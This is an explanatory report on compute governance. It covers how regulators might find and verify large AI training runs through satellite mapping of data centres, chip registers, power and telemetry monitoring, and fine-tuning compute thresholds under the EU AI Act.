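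Newer chips shrink every row of the table. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the computation a chip does per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. After three years of such growth, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would need about 10 MW instead of 40, which is right at the limit of detection. But developers have also been making their largest runs bigger. Ansari reports that the computation in frontier runs has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. If both trends continued, the power needed for a frontier run of fixed length would grow by

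4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5 times a year.

The most advanced runs would thus become easier to spot, while runs at any fixed compute threshold would become harder to spot. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is already too small for satellites to find reliably.

A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, since doubling the length of a run halves the number it needs. Competition discourages this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a run lasting more than about four and a half months would fall behind one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. If regulation slowed the whole industry, developers would have less reason to hurry, and the longest worthwhile run in Rahman's example would be about two years. A strict limit on AI development could therefore make slower, smaller covert runs more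 attractive, although a longer run also gives investigators more time to find it.

### How Epoch AI maps data centres

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, maps large AI data centres using public information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process, which has roughly five steps:

1. **Leads.** Researchers read company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it.
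2. **Permits.** Data centres normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators. The permit documents give the number and power of the generators, and sometimes the owner's name and the building plans.
3. **Images.** Researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three.
4. **Power.** They count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove.
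5. **Chips.** They divide the estimated power by the power each chip needs, using sales records to judge which chips the owner is likely to have.

For example, Epoch's researchers learned from a newspaper report that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, which narrowed their search to that county. They found a large area of freshly cleared land there, looked more closely and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

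In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says that cooling is useful for estimating a site's power because the group often has little direct information about it. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 MW.

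To estimate the number of chips, the researchers also have to allow for the other equipment in each server and the network. If a site supplies 100 MW to its computers, each chip draws 1 kW and the other equipment raises the total by 74%, the site has about

100,000 kW ÷ (1 kW × 1.74) ≈ 57,000 chips.

Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. It compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier runs use. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as the table above assumes, so a run that used its chips equally efficiently would need about half as many.

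Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value should usually be between about 71 and 140 MW. However, Epoch adjusted its model using some of the same sites it tests the model on, so the errors at new sites may be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers also mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is impossible for a building of that size. They try to catch such mistakes by comparing sources. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building.

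Epoch AI's map of AI data centers has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites by August 2026, and its latest count is 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 MW, about six times the power of the largest run in the table.

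In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A regulator might cover more, because Epoch deliberately concentrates on the largest recent sites and has no power to demand documents. But most of the companies Epoch tracks are not hiding their sites. Some announce their projects to investors, and nearly all have to apply for permits, so Epoch's coverage cannot show how many secret sites a similar search would find.

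Some known data centres also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. It warns that sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention, could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing power.

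### Checking companies' claims

Satellite images can also show whether a company is telling the truth about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centres with what their owners said or had permission to do. Its author had helped annotate Epoch's images, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's methods.

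In October 2024 the construction firm Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the day before supported this. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame was not close to complete until around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges, but its timetable was also slipping. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

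At the original Colossus site in Memphis, the company then known as xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. Local people complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

In both cases, investigators knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction at known sites than for finding new ones, since even very large data centres may look too ordinary to identify without prior information. This view is less optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit, partly because a search covers so many ordinary buildings that even a low false-alarm rate could flag more ordinary buildings than data centres.

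A government could afford the images. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering a country the size of Spain would cost at least $7.5 million. Analysts could spend less by looking for cleared land in free, lower-resolution images and buying detailed ones only of the places that interest them. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which may help distinguish a working data centre from a warehouse.

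According to the study, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is hard to learn the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. Epoch has since produced useful estimates of power, but it still infers the chips from sales data and the owner's usual purchases.

### Owners and users

A developer often trains its models in a data centre that belongs to someone else. Amazon owns the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses. Epoch AI says the contracts for a particular site are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of the building may not show who uses it or how much. A licensing rule for AI developers would normally apply to the user, and satellite images cannot identify the user.

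A domestic regulator can ask the owner. Ansari notes that cloud companies, which rent out computing, already record for billing how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, much as a pharmacy can divide its orders among distributors, and only someone who combined the providers' records would see the total. These records also leave out developers that own their chips.

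A building's owner may not know what its customers are doing with the chips. Whether a regulator can work this out from power use and other signals is a separate question.

### Hidden sites

The estimates above mostly assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, a regulator cannot rule out secret sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that have strong security and are well hidden, for example underwater. It suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised equipment for data centres, since an operator needs much more than chips.

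A government has more ways to hide a site than a company does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large data centre without using the public grid. A company would have to buy its electricity or generating equipment and would usually need planning permission.

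Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site a search could find, but not how long it would take. Construction times give some indication. Epoch AI found that large data centres took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of power. A regulator that compared images of the same area every month would probably notice such a project well before training began. It would have much less warning if a developer moved chips into an existing building, and a 100-day run might finish before anyone had a reason to look inside.

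### Smuggled and missing chips

A regulator can also look for chips that have disappeared from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its worldwide data to a particular company. Better records would probably identify the owners of many more, but they expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

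A government with full access to sales records could do better. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China to control AI chips. It reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If the other 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, about 300,000 would be left, enough for two simultaneous runs of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To use them, someone would have to gather or link them without being noticed.

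Smuggling is one way chips disappear from the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent remotely, which US rules generally allow.

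Epoch reached this estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of these allegations in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduced the total. It then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This adjustment matters a great deal. Before any reduction, the same cases would imply:

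| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 350,000 |
| 25% | about 1.1 million |
| 10% | about 2.8 million |

Epoch chose 25% as its central figure, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Epoch's other method multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by how much each might sell, using reporters' interviews and photographs. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Other analysts arrived at similar figures. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. However, ChinaTalk built on the think tank's estimate, and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

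Trade statistics provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because an exporter who lies to Malaysian customs has no reason to lie to Chinese customs. But the gap does not prove smuggling, because countries also classify goods and record their origin differently.

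The smuggled chips may not all be in one place. Dealers told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. The cases are also better evidence about export controls than about a domestic licensing office, because selling these chips is legal inside China, so American officials cannot rely on the local police to find them. But the cases show that chip makers and their governments can lose track of a large number of chips after a sale.

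Satellites can still help with large Chinese sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had computing capacity equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Training across several sites

A developer can spread its chips across several sites. In ordinary training, every chip works on a small part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and start the next step. They do this so often that data centres use connections carrying 400 gigabits a second or more, thousands of times the speed of a home internet connection.

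Low-communication training reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on different data. The sites then exchange their changes, average them and continue from the result. Exchanging changes every 50 steps instead of after every step cuts the data sent to a fiftieth, and compression can reduce it further. The best-known version, DiLoCo, dates from 2023.

This method needs more computation to produce an equally good model, because the copies diverge between exchanges and the average of two good sets of changes can be worse than either. The extra computation generally grows with the number of copies.

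Developers have lawful reasons to split a training run between sites despite the drawbacks, because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Rahman describes an earlier study that considered linking 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of cable. They would draw 10 GW in total, or about 435 MW each, so every one would be easy to spot in satellite images. Splitting a run between large sites therefore does not hide it, but a regulator who found one site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger run.

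Small sites are a greater problem for the regulator, but nobody has yet trained a frontier model using them. The largest published run using DiLoCo methods by May 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. It took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which 140 of the chips in the table above could do in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about a thousand times larger. Rahman reports that Covenant-72B matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

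Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined and well-funded developer could evade existing and proposed compute thresholds by spreading training over many small sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI. The simulation extrapolates to much larger runs from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion sound but the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For now, the extra expense makes the method unattractive to developers who can legally use one large site.

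### Chip records, inspections and whistleblowers

If a run no longer needs a conspicuous building, regulators have to look for the chips and the people who handle them. Rahman rates several ways of doing this:

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
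| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, not the results of trials.

A chip register would record who owns each chip, when it changes hands and when its owner scraps it. The register could start with very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-speed memory those processors need. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the system began. Spreading a run across sites wastes computing power, so a developer who did this would need more chips and have more of them to hide.

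Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Current chips lack this feature, and owners cannot add it to many of them. Older chips would therefore remain a gap for as long as they were useful, particularly since developers can now mix old and new chips in a single run.

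Whistleblowers become more useful as an operation grows. Rahman argues that a developer with hundreds of sites would need many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, any of whom might report it. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%.

With 200 people, the chance is about 87%. The real chance depends on how much the staff know and what they stand to gain or lose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. Insiders and defectors also supplied crucial leads about Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. But Rahman expects whistleblowers to be much less effective where a state can punish its own citizens for talking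 to foreigners.

Financial investigators could look for the chip purchases. A frontier-scale run spread over small sites would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in chips alone. Splitting the orders into small amounts would not necessarily hide them, since banks already look for customers who split cash payments to avoid reporting rules.

Once a regulator has a lead, it can send inspectors at short notice. The United States and Russia had a similar arrangement for each other's nuclear facilities from 2011, with 18 inspections a year. Inspectors who found one training site might learn from its records and equipment where the others were. But some newer training methods can continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time.

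## Large AI training runs: telling what the chips are doing

A regulator that has found a data centre still does not know what its chips are being used for. The same chips can train a model one week and run it for customers the next, and the cooling equipment outside runs in both cases. A site that draws 40 MW might be training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or serving a finished one to millions of users. A licence for frontier development would cover only the training. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by measuring moment-to-moment changes in the power use of a site or a chip.

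### The rhythm of training

Each time the chips in a large training run pause to combine their results, their power use drops. Kimpson and colleagues model a cycle of about a second, in which the chips compute for 55% to 80% of the time and draw roughly 30% less power while combining results. If the computers at a site drew 30 MW while computing, their draw would fall to about 21 MW and recover every second or so. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

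During inference, power use rises and falls, but not at one regular rate. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds new ones and drops finished ones at every step.

A billing meter that totals electricity every half hour cannot show the rhythm of a training run. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the high and low phases largely cancelled out, and the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 32%. Power-company records may help a regulator find a site, but it would have to install its own meter to recognise training, so the method is useful for supervising known sites but not for finding hidden ones.

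### Tests with simulated power

The 96% detection rate that Kimpson and colleagues reported in October 2026 comes from simulated five-minute recordings. One large training run used 90% of a data centre's computing power in half of the recordings, and inference used that share in the other half. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the remaining 10% in all of them.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. A detector that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with more. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a changing tone. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping slices and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each slice. It then picks one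 frequency per slice so as to maximise

score = (total prominence − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ 36.

Training leaves a continuous trail, so the best path scores highly and incurs little penalty. During inference, the most prominent frequency jumps at random, so a path that followed it would incur a penalty for every jump. This method found every training run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift.

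Kimpson and colleagues tried to disguise training with 46 combinations of method and intensity, and their detector still caught at least 95% of the recordings in 43 of them. A further disguise hid 73% of recordings, but the operator needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. For the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in the last section, that would mean about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000, or 193 days instead of 100, so the operator would have a larger site or a longer run to conceal. The researchers measured the 93% increase on a model with only 30 million parameters and do not know whether it would be the same for frontier models.

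A greater weakness is that nobody has checked the method at a real data centre. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but companies keep facility-scale data private. The researchers built the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They plan a test on real hardware but do not yet have the equipment.

### Measurements on real chips

Other experiments have used real chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of its current. The recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 non-AI uses. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It relied heavily on the moment when the chip updates the model's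 parameters, a step that never happens in inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a test for parameter updates raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

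A classifier that learns to recognize training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Tom Kimpson instead tries to recognize the declared work. The operator declares what a chip will do, the regulator records the chip doing it, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different from the recording.

Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of measured current from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor had learned from no examples of prohibited training, disguised or not, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained it, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

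The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but half an hour is too short a test to rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip.

The method also depends on a sound reference recording. If the recording leaves out a lawful activity, the failure is obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can end up treating training as normal. It then raises no alarm on hidden training or on lawful work, so the regulator has no sign that anything is wrong.

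Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and that they spread it over several sessions, because a monitor using a recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same lawful work on other days. He also suggests testing the monitor with training that the regulator knows about, though a faulty monitor may pass this test by catching obvious training and still miss disguised training.

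An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI computing set it off almost continuously, so the regulator would need a recording of every kind of work a company does. Kimpson did not test how well the method performs when there are many kinds to recognize. His experiment used one small model on one chip, while frontier runs use thousands of chips.

### Readings from inside the chip

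Chips also measure their own power, temperature and memory use, among other things. These readings, known as telemetry, do not reveal the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of them, taken once a second, to train a classifier that separates training from everything else. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The classifier was 98.2% accurate, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the time windows without training.

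They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen. Its detection rate averaged 92.2% against unfamiliar disguises, but was only 43% to 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise than training on one, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%.

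Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training will always have drawbacks. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. An evader can move the extra energy use around or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it.

The results hold only if the readings are genuine. A company that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, but a customer who rents chips from a cloud company usually does not control that software. A domestic regulator could therefore ask cloud companies to monitor their customers with a method like this one, but developers that own their data centres would need chips with tamper-proof reporting.

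### How longer observation reduces false alarms

If a regulator checked each of 100 lawful sites every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 288 false alarms a day. If an inspector needed two hours to clear each one, the regulator would need more than 70 inspectors for this alone. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate is higher, at 3.06% of 30-second windows, so a single lawful chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

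The regulator can do much better by investigating only sites that set off ten or more alarms in a day. If the errors are independent, a lawful site reaches ten about once in 1,300 days, so 100 such sites together cause one needless investigation roughly every two weeks. A training site whose disguise hid 73% of windows would still set off about 78 alarms a day.

But disguise works better for some runs than others. Kimpson and colleagues found that some disguised runs triggered an alarm in at most 2% of windows. A run at 2% would set off about six alarms a day and usually escape the rule of ten.

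Their own test adds up the evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm once it is strong enough. They set its false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run and applied it to 200 simulated runs under each of two strong disguises:

| Time watched | Runs caught, disguise needing 267% more computation | Runs caught, disguise needing 93% more computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
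| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

If the regulator restarted this test every day at 100 lawful sites, it would expect about one false alarm every ten days. It can wait a day because a frontier run lasts for months. But waiting longer would not let it catch every run, because for 25 of the 200 runs under the cheaper disguise, the evidence did not tend to grow.

Waiting also helps only with errors that vary by chance. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a regular rhythm, and so do some chips' power controls. Either could set off the detector all day, just as a badly calibrated instrument repeats its error in every plutonium inventory. The regulator would have to learn what causes the rhythm at each site and allow for it. Lawful work would also trigger the detector at a company licensed to fine-tune models or carry out small training runs.

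### Declared work and re-running

The regulator can learn more if the operator has to cooperate. An operator could keep a register of what each chip did and when, and the regulator could check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a prohibited run. This resembles accounting for nuclear material.

The lower the compute threshold, the more complete the register has to be. Over a year, the 29,000-chip site from the last section would provide about 10.6 million chip-days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use 2.9 million chip-days, so the operator could rule one out by accounting for about 73% of its chips' time. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would use only 290,000, so the operator would have to account for more than 97%.

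An operator could also invent entries. To catch this, the regulator can repeat a random sample of the declared work and check that the results match. If 2.7% of the entries were false and each re-run reliably exposed a false one, then a sample of 100 would include at least one false entry with a probability of

1 − 0.973<sup>100</sup> ≈ 94%.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator commits to its records in advance and keeps the detailed evidence. The regulator later chooses a random part of it, and the operator must enter that part into a secure computer that releases only an agreed answer.

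Re-running requires access to an AI company's most valuable secrets, including its code and model parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Rival governments would struggle to agree on one. A domestic regulator could make re-running a condition of the licence, though it would still have to protect what it learned.

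A successful re-run shows that the declared work was real, but the chips may have done other work as well. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine whether a power meter could rule this out. The basic relationship is

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead.

A meter measures only total energy. On an Nvidia A100, one operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the data. A chip that spent 219 joules on computing could have done anywhere from 100 trillion to 199 trillion operations.

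In a demonstration, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's full capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain. That is about as much work as the chip would do if it trained a model full-time at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. But the hidden work used a low-precision number format that the researchers consider unsuitable for training a frontier model.

The upper limit on the work a meter could miss is higher still, at 116% of capacity. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the regulator also re-ran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, the limit would fall to about 34%. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power would reduce it to 5.9%. But regulators have no practical way to verify the clock speed yet, and without it, re-running the work barely lowers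 the limit. A meter may therefore help a regulator recognise training, but not determine whether the run has crossed a compute threshold.

### What is ready to use

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that most of the other tools it reviewed needed years of research. Experiments since then have tested some of these tools, but mostly on single chips or in simulations.

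| Check | What the regulator needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras | Entry to the building | Available now |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Entry and control over network equipment | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Site power meter | A fast meter on the power supply | Method tested only in simulation |
| Current probe | Access to the chips and, for Kimpson's method, a witnessed recording of lawful work | Tested on one chip at a time |
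| Built-in telemetry | Readings that the operator cannot falsify | Tested on nine chip types, but tamper-proof reporting does not exist |
| Partial re-running | Code, data and model parameters in a trusted data centre | Years of development needed |

Regulators could restrict large training runs, rather than detect them, by limiting the connections between chips. A chip that answers questions in text sends and receives very little data compared with one in a large training run. A regulator could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but allow only slow connections between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limits would also hamper lawful services that handle images or video, and developers may get around them as methods for training with less communication improve.

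A secure processor beside each AI chip could provide tamper-proof reporting from inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The 2024 report estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software still did not exist.

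## Fine-tuning, copying and cheaper training

Power meters and chip records work best for detecting long training runs on many chips. Someone who starts from a finished model may need only a day on one chip. A developer who waits a few years may be able to train a model as capable as today's best from scratch, with a hundredth of the computation. Neither would need a site that satellites could find.

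### How much computation fine-tuning takes

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a common approximation for the computation that goes into training a large language model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 novels, would therefore take

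6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

At the speed assumed earlier for large runs, one chip would finish the fine-tuning in about 29 hours and use about 41 kilowatt-hours of electricity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models seem to learn from around 15 trillion tokens in their initial training. For a model of this size, that training would take 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 150,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

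A single chip may not have enough memory for the job. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. A developer could spread the work over 16 chips and finish in about two hours, or use a cheaper method. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes one called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A variant also stores the original parameters at four bits each, which shrinks this model to about 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip.

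Reinforcement learning can take far more computation. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has to write every attempt before it can learn from it, which adds about a third to the computation per token. If the same model made 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, this would take about 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 9% of the first training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much computation as the model's first training.

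Caputo warned early in 2025 that compute thresholds could miss the real source of new capabilities if developers relied less on ever larger first training runs. The Commission's guidelines, published that July, partly address this concern by including fine-tuning in a model's total compute, along with the compute used to produce private training data, even data the developer throws away.

### The one-third guideline

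The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting its training. Many people fine-tune models that others have published, and the Commission did not want to treat them all as providers. Under its guidelines, an outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that this test applies only to outsiders. A model legally remains the same model however much further its original developer trains it.

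If a modifier cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold for that type of model. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for others. The substitute can be much stricter than the main test. If a developer used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and kept the number secret, an outsider modifying the model could become a provider after using a tenth of the computation that the main test would allow.

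To apply the guideline, the Commission has to know how much computation went into both the original and the modification, and who controlled the work. The Commission relies mainly on the parties' own estimates, which are allowed a 30% margin of error. If a modifier reports using 30% of the original computation, and the two estimates are off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 16% or as high as 56%. The Commission may also need to trace a model's history. If three firms each added 20% in turn, only someone who knew about all three would see that the total was 60%.

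Modifiers who report nothing are harder to deal with, because even those above the limit can use quite small sites:

| Original model | One-third limit | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10 | 14 kW |
| The 70-billion-parameter model above | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 610 | 0.9 MW |
| Computation unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 960 | 1.4 MW |
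| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 9,600 | 14 MW |

Only the last of these exceeds the 10 MW at which satellites become reliable. California's legislature chose a limit of about the same size in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues), the bill would have covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

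The European Commission expects few modifiers to become providers. Its *General FAQ* says this happens only "in exceptional circumstances", and its guidelines describe the test as mainly forward-looking. Most modifiers who do qualify need only document their own changes, but those who modify a model with systemic risk take on the heavier duties for such models.

The amount of computation is also a rough guide to how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some methods change a model far more cheaply than others, and that it is much easier to remove a skill or knowledge than to add one. They conclude that regulators cannot predict a change in behaviour from computation without experiments on each common method. They suggest comparing the two models' answers directly, for instance with a score that corrects for chance:

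similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models give the same answer to 85% of a test's questions, and two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so on 70%, the score is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. A regulator could run such a test without seeing any chips, but it would have to know that the modified model existed and be able to query it.

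### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its parameters. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it by sending the teacher large numbers of questions through an ordinary customer account.

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, or about 16.6 million in total. Anthropic counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 690 exchanges per account.

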